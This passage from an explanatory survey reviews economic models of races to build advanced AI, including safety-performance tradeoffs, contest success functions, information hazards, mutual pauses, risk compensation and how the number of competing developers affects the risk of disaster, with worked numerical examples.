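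Two features of the model matter more than the method. One is the fixed prize. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the second claim is not strictly true if a stronger system is worth more to its owner, or if developers value having advanced AI sooner. A subsidised developer far ahead of its rivals would then still want to use compute to improve performance. That seems likely for companies that sell access to their systems, since customers pay for what a system can do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives more weight to the commercial side by modelling firms that sell to consumers, with prices and sales that depend on what consumers want.

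The model also fixes the set of developers, so nobody can enter the race or fully leave it. This is a problem for the claim about large subsidies, which are meant to drive rivals out. At θ = 0 and with independent risks, a developer that has given up on performance can still cause a disaster, even though it has built nothing. A real company that shut down its research would presumably no longer pose that risk. Cheaper compute might also attract newcomers, and the claim about the price of compute doesn't account for them.

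*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that choose when to deploy. It finds that competition can cause a race to the bottom, in which firms deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, especially when their technologies are similar. But competition can also cause too little entry, because firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Too little entry can't arise in a model with a fixed list of competitors.

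### When is it worth cutting corners?

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a post by rk, who worked on it with Nuño Sempere, gives a simpler calculation of when a developer gains by moving resources from safety to performance. The calculation applies to two developers when only the winner can cause a disaster.

Write g_1 for the probability that developer 1's system is safe if it wins, and g_2 for the rival's. Developer 1 gets a value of a if its own safe system wins, b if the rival's safe system wins, and 0 if there is a disaster. It expects

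q × a × g_1 + (1 − q) × b × g_2

Moving a few researchers from safety to performance raises q and lowers g_1. Comparing the two effects and dividing by q × a × g_1 shows that the move pays if

(percentage fall in g_1) / (percentage rise in q) < 1 − (b × g_2) / (a × g_1)

The right-hand side is the share of its expected value that the developer would lose if the rival won instead. If the developer regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, b is 0 and the right-hand side is 1. If the developer would be almost as happy for the rival to win, the right-hand side is close to 0 and hardly any loss of safety is worth accepting. The right-hand side can be negative when the rival is much more careful, in which case the developer may do best to shift resources towards safety and accept a lower chance of winning.

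Under the share formula, one percent more performance raises q by (1 − q) percent. A developer will therefore accept a fall in its own safety of up to

(1 − q) × (1 − (b × g_2) / (a × g_1)) percent

in exchange for one percent more performance. With b = 0, that is 0.5 percent in an even race, 0.1 percent for a developer with a 90 percent chance of winning, and 0.9 percent for one with a 10 percent chance. The underdog has the most reason to cut corners.

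Jensen and colleagues' payoffs fit the test if a = 1 + d and b = d. When the disaster cost equals the prize (d = 1), b is half of a. If both developers are equally safe, this halves the loss of safety each would accept. If the rival is twice as safe, no loss of safety is worth accepting.

The test can also be used to find the race's equilibrium. Suppose that two equal developers have fixed budgets, that a system's performance equals the fraction x of the budget spent on improving it, and that the system is safe with probability 1 − x. With b = 0, the share formula leads both developers to spend a third of their budgets on performance, so the outcome is safe 67 percent of the time. If b is half of a, they spend a fifth, and the outcome is safe 80 percent of the time.

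If the best performer were certain to win, each developer could gain by spending slightly more on performance than its rival, and they would keep outdoing each other until nothing was left for safety. Rk's post attributes this to a cliff in the payoffs, where a tiny loss of safety greatly raises the chance of winning and so always looks worthwhile. This happens even if each developer would much prefer the rival's safe system to a disaster. The share formula has no such cliff, so at some point the loss of safety outweighs the extra chance of winning.

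Rk also considers a reckless rival that will probably win and probably cause a disaster. Developer 1 is assumed not to mind who wins as long as the system is safe. As it shifts toward the rival's priorities, its chance of winning rises linearly to one half and its safety falls linearly to the rival's level. With the post's arithmetic corrected by a commenter, the developer should cut safety only while its chance of winning is below 25 percent. Even a developer with no selfish interest in winning may therefore take extra risks, because its safe system does no good if the reckless rival wins.

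### Ord's case against a race to the bottom

In *AI races*, an unpublished article, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a simple model with few assumptions to argue that developers are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety. A laboratory that cuts its safety work may win, but it may also cause a disaster it would hate. When safety is very low, all the laboratories have better options. They could choose one laboratory at random to continue while the others drop out, or enforce an agreement on part of the work, such as publishing their safety research.

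In the example with two equal developers, independent risks and θ = 0, each developer expects an equilibrium profit of about 1.5 percent of the prize, and the outcome is safe 35 percent of the time. Both would expect more profit if they tossed a coin and the loser left the race, which would also remove the loser's risk. The remaining developer would need almost no performance, since it would have no rival. It would raise s to about 3.5, making the outcome safe 78 percent of the time, and would expect to keep 60 percent of the prize after paying for safety. Before the toss, each developer would therefore expect 30 percent of the prize, about twenty times its profit from racing.

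Developers can still end up in a bad equilibrium when a better option exists for everyone. *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives an example in which a risky action triples a developer's payoff but adds an independent 50 percent chance that everyone gets nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1, and if both take the risk, each expects 0.75. But a developer that takes the risk alone expects 1.5, and one that plays safe against a risk-taker expects 0.5. So each takes the risk whatever the other does.

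The coin toss has the same problem, because the winner has little reason to build up its performance and the loser could re-enter the race and take the lead with a small investment. Ord's alternatives therefore need a way to hold the loser to the result. Rival companies might do this through a contract or a merger, but rival governments would find it much harder.

Jensen and colleagues' model has an equilibrium with no safety. With independent risks and θ = 0, if one developer spends nothing on safety, disaster is certain whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to invest in anything. This is hard to take as a forecast, because the disaster happens even though neither developer has built anything. In the other equilibrium, safety is well below what the developers would choose together but well above zero. Ord's conclusion holds there because a developer whose system will almost certainly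 fail gains very little from a better chance of winning.

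## What changes when a small lead counts for more?

In the earlier example with fixed budgets, two equal developers reach a safe outcome 67 percent of the time under the share formula, but never if the best performer is certain to win. Many other rules lie between these two. They differ in how much a small lead raises the chance of winning, and in whether the lead is measured as a ratio or a difference.

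The table gives the stronger developer's chance of winning under four rules.

| Performance of the two developers | Share formula | Ratio form, m = 2 | Logistic form, m = 1 | Leader always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 80% | 73% | 100% |
| 12 and 11 | 52% | 54% | 73% | 100% |
| 20 and 10 | 67% | 80% | 99.995% | 100% |

Under the logistic form, adding 10 to both performances doesn't change either side's chance of winning, but multiplying both by 10 turns a modest advantage into near-certain victory. The share formula depends only on the ratio of the two performances, so multiplying both by 10 has no effect, while adding 10 to both reduces the leader's chance of winning.

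The logistic form is

q_i = e^(m k_i) / (e^(m k_1) + ... + e^(m k_n))

where k_i is developer i's performance level and m is decisiveness. A lead of one point multiplies the odds by e^m, which is about 2.7 when m = 1, wherever on the scale the two developers are. The model of AI laboratories in which each month of head start multiplies the odds by a fixed factor uses the same rule, with time as the level.

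### The same formula on another scale

The logistic form looks like a rival to the share formula, but a change of scale turns one into the other, just as it converts Elo ratings into playing strengths. Define p_i = e^(m k_i). The logistic form then becomes

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + ... + p_n)

Jia and colleagues point out that the logistic form is the share-of-total formula applied to the exponential of each developer's level. Levels of 2 and 1 correspond to performances of about 7.4 and 2.7, so the leader's chance of winning is 7.4 divided by the total, or 73 percent. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages put the logistic form in the ratio family because it satisfies the consistency axiom.

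Choosing between the two forms means making an assumption about how effort turns into p. If the level k rises with the logarithm of investment, p is a power of investment, as in Jensen and colleagues' model. If k rises in direct proportion to investment, p grows exponentially, and an extra million dollars multiplies a developer's odds by the same factor whether the developer has already spent one million or a billion.

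The Hex experiments favour the logarithm, because each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of Elo points. If the return to compute had been exponential, each tenfold increase would have added ten times as many points as the one before.

### Rivals that don't compete

One attraction of the exponential version is that rivals can choose to spend nothing on competing. Hirshleifer gives an example with a prize of 100, a cost of 1 per unit of effort and m = 0.04, where effort itself is the level. One more unit of effort raises a competitor's chance by m × q(1 − q), which is at most one percentage point. That increase is worth at most 1, the cost of the unit, so neither side gains by starting to compete. Both spend nothing and expect 50. Under the share formula, each would spend 25 and expect 25 after costs.

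One side can also give up. If the prize is worth 400 to one competitor and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing but still wins 7 percent of the time. Under the share formula, they would spend 64 and 16, and the second would win 20 percent of the time.

*The n-player Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2024) extends the analysis to any number of competitors. When luck plays a large or moderate part, at most one competitor makes any effort. When luck plays a small part, at least some competitors randomise how much effort they make. The first result poorly describes an industry in which several laboratories spend heavily at once, although more than one competitor could be active if marginal costs rose with effort.

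### When the strongest team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of a race to build AI, in which luck plays no part once the teams' capabilities and safety levels are set. Each of n teams has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s builds AI first, and its system is safe with probability s. If the system is unsafe, everybody gets zero.

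A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety. That point matters a great deal if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and very little if they range from 0 to 10, so µ, the top of the range, measures how much capability counts compared with abandoning safety.

The other parameter is enmity, written here as η. A team gets 1 if its own safe system wins and 1 − η if a rival's does. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

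Suppose first that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team leads the next by Δ. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/η, capped at 1, where η is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6. In the two-team case, its rival chooses 0.3, which makes their scores equal, and the leader wins the tie. The rival could overtake by cutting its safety slightly, but its expected payoff would then be a little under 0.3, and it already expects half of 0.6, or 0.3, from the leader's victory. If the teams are equally capable, Δ is zero and both abandon safety completely.

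If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x / (1 + η(n − 1)), so weaker teams take more risk. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose s = µ/(ηn). In both cases s cannot exceed 1.

The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to µ = 2 and gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
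|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk. In this table, more information raises it too, and Armstrong and colleagues call their result an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, but either of the other two cases can be the riskiest. For example, with two teams and µ and η both at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

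When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Public capabilities create danger whenever the two best teams are close in capability. As µ grows and skill matters more, the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so secrecy becomes safer than openness.

The same reasoning explains why extra teams, which usually add danger, can sometimes reduce it. With private information, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

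Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared technology. Bova and colleagues examine another way, a windfall clause, in which every developer promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the developers pledge half, and regard the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 62.5 percent of its original value. With an original enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead then raises its safety from 0.30 to 0.48. But two equal developers still choose zero safety unless they pledge everything, because even the smallest lead still decides the race.

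### Putting luck back in

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but let the weaker side win sometimes. Each of the two competing states has a performance level equal to its capability minus its safety, k = x − s. The logistic form converts these levels into each state's chance of winning. As m grows without limit, a win for the state with the higher level approaches certainty, and the model gives the same results as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

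Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons for using the logistic form. Research involves luck, so a weaker team can make the discovery first. The size of the gap also matters. Scientists on the Manhattan Project and in the Soviet biological weapons programme said that the danger of a rival catching up led them to favour performance over safety. Both reasons would support the share formula equally well. The logistic form has a practical advantage here because performance is capability minus safety, which can be negative, and the share formula does not work with negative values.

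The effect of decisiveness is easiest to see when two states know that they are equally capable. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth ηs more to it than losing, because it gets s instead of (1 − η)s. The price is a loss of ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when m η s/4 = 1/2, so

s = 2/(mη)

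or 1 if that is smaller. The table sets enmity at 1 and compares equal states with a pair in which one is 0.5 ahead.

| Decisiveness m | Safe outcome, equal states | Safe outcome, one state 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 92% |
| 5 | 40% | 53% |
| 10 | 20% | 42% |
| Leader always wins | 0% | 50% |

When luck dominates, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chance of winning so little that equal states don't do it at all. The unequal pair is slightly less safe, because the laggard has less to lose and lowers its safety to 78 percent. Once m reaches 5, equality is more dangerous. Equality is also the only case in the table where making the race more decisive always increases the danger. A state that is 0.5 ahead is safer when it is certain to win than when m = 10, because it can no longer lose through bad luck.

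Emery-Xu and colleagues average risk over all possible capabilities. They prove that when capabilities are private or nobody knows them, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher in a fully decisive race than in a fully random one. In their simulations of the public case, risk rises sharply with decisiveness (m), then falls slightly once m is above 20.

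### Is it safer for rivals to know where they stand?

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous than openness when m is below 6, and openness is more dangerous above that. So the information hazard appears only in fairly decisive races.

Both cases become safer as m falls, but at different rates. States that can see they are nearly equal cut far fewer corners, because doing so was worthwhile only while a tiny lead decided the race. When capabilities are secret, much of the risk comes from states that know they are weak and hope their rival is too. Making the outcome depend slightly more on luck barely changes their incentives, and it also lets them win more often.

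The size of the hazard also varies. For the same µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent with or without secrecy when the leader always wins. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the two risks were 33 and 42 percent, so the difference at this extreme depends heavily on the other parameters.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think m is high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed and the American government was spending far more on development. They interpret this as a rise in decisiveness that made the race riskier. The timing fits, but the United States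 had also entered the war by then, which would have increased its enmity towards Germany regardless of progress in physics.

Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Mistaken beliefs mattered, though a race to build hundreds of missiles is quite different from a race to invent something first.

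In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories published their capabilities research while still investing significantly in safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model would not predict this of close rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about how the technology would develop. Low enmity or a fear of regulation would also explain it. They warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

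The paper also allows the loser to affect safety. The overall chance of a safe outcome becomes γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's. When states don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and enmity is 1, reducing γ from 1 to 0.5 halves the safety level they choose (if it was already below 1). Safety falls because of the same free-riding that lowers it under independent risks. Simulations with public capabilities also suggest that lowering γ reduces safety.

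### When would a state choose to pause?

States in these models can choose any level of safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give states only two options, because they think governments decide this way. The states in their model compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. A state can pause, which makes its system completely safe, or race, which leaves a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins. The 15 percent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

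A safe victory is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a disaster costs every state C. The chances follow the logistic form. (Roussel and colleagues use a measure of uncertainty that equals 1/m.) Racing raises a state's level by 0.15, the amount of safety it gives up, so it multiplies the odds by

r = e^(0.15m)

which is about 4.5 when m = 10 and 2.1 when m = 5.

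Take two equally capable states. If one pauses, the other also prefers to pause when

C ≥ W(1 − 1/r)/0.3 − 1

If one races, the other prefers to pause only when

C ≥ 0.85W(r − 1)/0.3 − 1

These conditions give the following thresholds for the cost of disaster, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

| Decisiveness m | Winner's advantage W | A mutual pause is stable above | Each state pauses whatever the other does above |
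|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Above the higher threshold, self-interest alone is enough to make both pause. When the leader always wins, there is no higher threshold for equal states, because a state that paused while the other raced would be certain to lose.

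A gap in capability can also make pausing best for one state and racing best for the other. Suppose that one state is 0.2 ahead, m = 10, W = 1 and the harm from a disaster is twice the value of winning. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. The laggard does best to race, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion", and it persists until the harm reaches about 3.6 times the value of winning.

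The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a state that expects human extinction if things go wrong could easily put C above 9. But "pause" has an unusual meaning in the model. Two states that both pause still finish the technology safely, and one of them still wins, which makes pausing more attractive than a moratorium with no agreed end. Roussel and colleagues also describe their uncertainty parameter as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula always produces a winner, so the parameter actually measures how much luck affects who gets there first.

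The paper argues that governments increasingly see the cost as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it does not establish whether any government's C is closer to 1 or to 10, and the conclusion depends on that.

The thresholds depend on r, the factor by which racing multiplies a state's odds, and don't require the logistic form. The share formula gives the same thresholds if we assume that racing multiplies performance by 4.5.

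### Safety breakthroughs and greater risk-taking

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) offers an interactive model in which a discovery that makes AI safer at little cost may not reduce the danger of a race. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool, attributes this to risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Seat belts and bicycle helmets are the familiar examples. Competition strengthens the effect, because a developer can use the discovery to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk, and its rivals can do the same.

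A small example shows how the amount of compensation depends on the contest. Suppose two equal developers have an enmity of 1 and only the winner can cause a disaster. A system with performance p is safe with probability 0.9 − p. Under the share formula, both choose a performance of 0.3, and the outcome is safe 60 percent of the time. A breakthrough then makes every system 9 percentage points more likely to be safe at any given performance. Both developers respond by raising their performance to 0.33, which cancels a third of the improvement and leaves the outcome safe 66 percent of the time.

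In the logistic form, p is the level and m is set to 10/3 to keep the starting point the same. After the breakthrough, both developers raise their performance to 0.39, and the outcome is still safe 60 percent of the time. The developers use the whole improvement to compete, and neither is more likely to win.

The difference arises because, under the share formula, an extra unit of performance raises a developer's odds by a smaller percentage the stronger the developer already is, so the temptation fades as performance grows. Under the logistic form, the percentage is constant. If the percentage increases with performance, the same breakthrough can make a safe outcome less likely. For example, when chances are proportional to e^(p²/0.18), there is an equilibrium in which the breakthrough lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 30 to 24 percent.

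Modeling Cooperation says total risk can also rise in its model, but only if the safety improvement works at all levels of performance and "a particular functional form" determines the winner. It considers both assumptions restrictive and the result highly unlikely to apply in practice.

Safety research cannot backfire when developers are unable to trade its benefits for performance. Developers that care little about safety may already be at a performance boundary, where further gains are impractical. They cannot use a breakthrough to build a stronger system, so the whole benefit goes to safety. Small improvements may therefore help most among reckless developers, since more careful ones can still trade the safety gain for performance. This assumes that the breakthrough doesn't move the boundary, but much safety research does make systems more useful.

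### What survives a change of form

Some conclusions hold under every contest success function considered here. A developer that is behind has more reason to cut corners than the one ahead of it. Sharing responsibility for disaster with a rival weakens each side's incentive to be careful. Greater hostility towards the rival lowers safety or, at best, leaves it unchanged. These effects depend on what competitors stand to gain and lose, and the choice of function changes only their size.

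Jensen and colleagues' result on the price of compute, with its threshold of θ = α/β for identical developers, is nearly as robust. The threshold stays the same if the ratio form with another m replaces the share formula, as long as an equilibrium exists, because multiplying both developers' performance by the same factor still doesn't affect the contest. But the level of safety depends on m. In the example with θ = α = β = 1, the odds against each developer causing a disaster are 2/m, so raising m from 1 to 1.5 lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 44 to 33 percent at any price of compute. Under a logistic form that uses performance itself as the level, cheaper compute would also make the contest more sensitive to proportional gains, so the threshold may not hold.

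The advice policymakers would most like to have is less secure, because it depends on how quickly extra performance raises the chance of winning. That rate affects whether it is dangerous for two laboratories to be level, whether they should publish their capabilities, and how much a safety breakthrough helps. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), in which looser restrictions make a technology more powerful in the contest, also has to assume something about that rate. Under the share formula, each further unit of performance adds less to the chance of winning than the last, which makes it one of the more reassuring rules a modeller could choose.

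## Do more developers make the race more dangerous?

If n equally strong developers compete under the share formula and one improves its performance by one percent, its chance of winning rises by (n − 1)/n² percentage points. That is 0.25 points with two developers and 0.09 with ten. The same decline makes each developer spend less money when there are more competitors.

Extra rivals therefore seem to make cutting corners less tempting, but they also leave each developer with a smaller chance of winning to lose in a disaster. With two developers, the same improvement adds 0.25 points to a 50 percent chance, a relative gain of 0.5 percent. With ten, it adds 0.09 points to a 10 percent chance, a relative gain of 0.9 percent. A developer that fears a disaster only because it would lose its winnings becomes more reckless as the number of developers grows, but one that considers a disaster equally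 bad however many rivals it has becomes more careful.

The economist Mattias Polborn has worked on two models with opposite results. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that the danger is greatest with two competitors and falls as more join. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, find that splitting an industry among more firms increases the danger.

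### When the least restrained developer sets the risk

Polborn's 2025 paper opens with the atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists in the United States and Germany feared that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. The side that built a bomb first would probably win the war, but nobody knew how large an explosion would set off that chain reaction.

In the model, each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology, x_i. For AI, this could be how much a developer lets its system do on its own. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger, so x_i is also the player's performance, and the ratio form picks the winner. A disaster happens if any player crosses a threshold whose position nobody knows. Write F(x) for the probability that the threshold is at x or below. Only the loosest player, at x_max, matters for the risk. A disaster costs every player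 1, losing safely is worth 0 and winning is worth V, so player i expects

(1 − F(x_max)) × q_i × V − F(x_max)

V measures how much risk a player will accept to win. A player with V = 0.1 would accept one extra percentage point of disaster risk to raise its chance of winning by ten points. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, at first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to take any chance of ending humanity, which corresponds to V = 0. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance was no more than about three in a million.

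All the players end up equally loose, even if they value winning differently, because any player stricter than the loosest one can match it and raise its chance of winning without raising the risk. For example, if m = 1 and two players have chosen 10 and 8, the stricter one wins 44 percent of the time. By moving up to 10, it would win 50 percent of the time, and the risk would stay the same because its rival is already at 10.

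Once everyone is at the same x, going further does add risk. Let ε(x) be the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding disaster when the loosest player loosens by one percent. If that chance falls from 60 to 58.8 percent, for example, ε is 2. A player that loosens by one percent raises its chance of winning by m(n − 1)/n² points, each worth V/100 if there is no disaster. Against this, a disaster would cost it 1 plus the winnings it expected, V/n. Loosening doesn't pay if

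m × V × (n − 1)/n² ≤ ε(x) × (1 + V/n)

The player with the highest V is the first to benefit from loosening safety, and the others then catch up. The most reckless player therefore determines the risk for everybody, however cautious the others are.

High decisiveness can make players reckless even when they care little about winning. In Polborn's numerical example, F rises in proportion to x, so ε equals the odds of disaster and the risk can be calculated directly from the condition. With two players and V = 0.1, the risk is 2.3 percent under the share formula, 6.7 percent at m = 3, and 42 percent at m = 30. If dropping all restraint carried a 50 percent risk, both players would drop it once m reached 42.

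All these figures describe the safest equilibrium. Every player dropping all restraint is always an equilibrium too, since a player that showed restraint alone would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Polborn cites an argument by Hirshleifer that players in games of this type will naturally settle on the best equilibrium. That seems easier for two players than for ten, because each has to trust all the others.

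### Is two the worst number?

Rearranging the condition for m = 1 gives the lowest ε at which the players stop loosening:

ε = V(n − 1) / (n(n + V))

This is V/(2(2 + V)) for two players and 2V/(3(3 + V)) for three. The value for three is larger when 4(2 + V) > 3(3 + V), or V > 1. A third player therefore lowers the risk only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a disaster. A fourth lowers it if V is below 5, and a fifth if V is below 11.

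The table gives the risk in the safest equilibrium under the share formula, with F proportional to x.

| Value of winning, V | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 33.9% | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| A disaster costs only the prize | 33.3% | 40.0% | 44.4% | 47.4% |

Polborn considers it a mild assumption that V is below 1. At V = 1, a player that was certain to survive without the prize would be willing to toss a coin between winning it and dying, which almost nobody would do. This argument is convincing for people and probably for governments, but less so for a company, which can lose no more than its own value. If its directors think only about profit, they lose little more than the prize in a disaster, and the last row of the table applies.

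The comparison also assumes that a newcomer is no more eager to win than the players already in the race. With two players at V = 0.1, adding an identical third player lowers the risk from 2.3 to 2.1 percent. If the third player has V = 1 instead, the risk rises to 14.3 percent. A larger field is more likely to include a player that eager to win.

The condition checks only whether a small step benefits a player. That is enough under the share formula, but when decisiveness (m) is high and there are many players, a large step may benefit a player even if a small one doesn't. With V = 0.1, m = 30 and ten players, the condition gives a risk of 21 percent. At that point, loosening by 10 percent would raise a player's chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent and add only two percentage points of risk. The lowest risk at which no such jump benefits a player is about 34 percent. The risk is still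 higher with two players, at 42 percent, but adding rivals lowers it much less than the condition implies.

### Splitting resources among more firms

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a firm is more likely to build AGI first if it is faster relative to its rivals. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

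Firms can expect to benefit from AGI as long as there are fewer of them than the critical number, at which extra resources start to add to the risk of disaster. When there are more, they race even though they expect AGI to harm them on average. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained to UChicago Harris that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. That could help to explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

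A small example based on the discovery race reproduces these results. It is simpler than their model and uses made-up numbers. Each of n firms has resources R and spends a fraction y_i of them on speed, which gives it a breakthrough rate of R × y_i a year. Its chance of being first is then its share of the total rate. If it is first, its AGI causes a disaster with probability y_i. The prize is 1, a disaster costs every firm d, and r is the discount rate. Firm i expects

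R × (y_i(1 − y_i) − d(y_1² + ... + y_n²)) / (r + R(y_1 + ... + y_n))

Suppose d is half the prize, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the industry's total resources would produce breakthroughs at a rate of one a year if spent entirely on speed.

| Firms | Chance that AGI causes a disaster | Each firm's expected payoff, as a share of the prize | Chance of disaster if all firms lose 90% of their resources |
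|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 58% | 26% |
| 2 | 27% | 20% | 31% |
| 4 | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| 8 | 36% | −9% | 35% |

The critical size here is four firms. The general formula is 2 + 1/d, where d is the loss from a disaster as a fraction of the prize, so if the loss were a tenth of the prize, the critical size would be twelve. With eight firms, each expects to lose 9 percent of the prize, but a firm that dropped out while the others carried on would expect to lose 16 percent.

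The last column shows why the effect of resources changes direction at the critical size. When there are few firms, AGI is worth having, so they want it soon. If resources are scarce, they face a long wait and shift towards speed to shorten it. If resources are plentiful, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so they can put more into safety. Above the critical size, firms would rather put AGI off. A firm with few resources can delay it noticeably by slowing down, but in a well-funded industry it will come soon whatever one firm does. At exactly four firms, AGI is worth nothing to them on average, so neither its timing nor their resources matter.

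### Mergers, resource limits and a public project

A limit on compute can backfire when there are few firms, so Dziuda suggests first reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the example, going from eight firms to two lowers the chance of disaster from 36 to 27 percent, and then cutting the two firms' resources by 90 percent would raise it to 31 percent. But the limit would also delay AGI by decades, and someone who expected safety methods to improve in the meantime might still prefer it.

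A firm can gain by binding itself to go more slowly. If one of the two firms commits to spending 20 percent of its resources on speed instead of 27, its rival cuts back to 25 percent. The chance of disaster falls from 27 to 23 percent, and both firms expect slightly more profit, although most of the benefit goes to the rival. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, another of the economists, concludes that a company may support regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve it of the pressure to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that firms in this model decide only once. A promise to slow down must therefore be binding, since a firm can't enforce it by threatening to speed up again.

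Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that a cautious public project can also help in some circumstances. According to the school, it would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. In the example, competitors become more careful if the project replaces a firm, but slightly less careful if it joins the existing firms. Three firms, each with the same resources as one of the original two, would face a 31 percent chance of disaster. If one of the three were a public project that spent only 10 percent of its resources on speed, the other two would cut the fraction they spend on speed from 31 to 28 percent, and the overall risk would fall to 25 percent. If a government instead added the project to a race between two firms, those firms would raise their fraction from 27 to 28 percent. The overall risk would still fall from 27 to 25 percent, because the project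 would sometimes win.

### Who can cause the disaster?

The two models differ in several ways, but the difference in who can cause the disaster is enough to reverse the answer. In Polborn's model, a player's recklessness endangers it whether it wins or loses, so the harm from a disaster hardly shrinks as the number of players grows. In the AGI example, a firm's recklessness matters only if that firm develops AGI first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model as an extension of Armstrong and colleagues' race, where only the winner's safety counts.

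We can make this one change in Polborn's model and leave everything else alone. A player that loosens by one percent still raises its chance of winning by m(n − 1)/n² points. But the extra danger now matters only in the 1/n of cases where it wins, and multiplying both sides by n gives

m × V × (n − 1)/n ≤ ε(x) × (1 + V)

The left-hand side increases with n for every value of V, so adding players always increases the risk. For V = 0.1 and m = 1, the table compares the two assumptions with a third, in which each player can cause a disaster independently.

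| Who can cause a disaster | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least restrained player | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Only the winner | 4.3% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Each player, independently | 4.6% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 8.5% |

With independent risks, each player is exactly as careful as in Polborn's model, and so becomes more careful as the field grows. The total risk rises anyway because more players can have an accident. (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a similar pattern when each laboratory adds its own hazard.)

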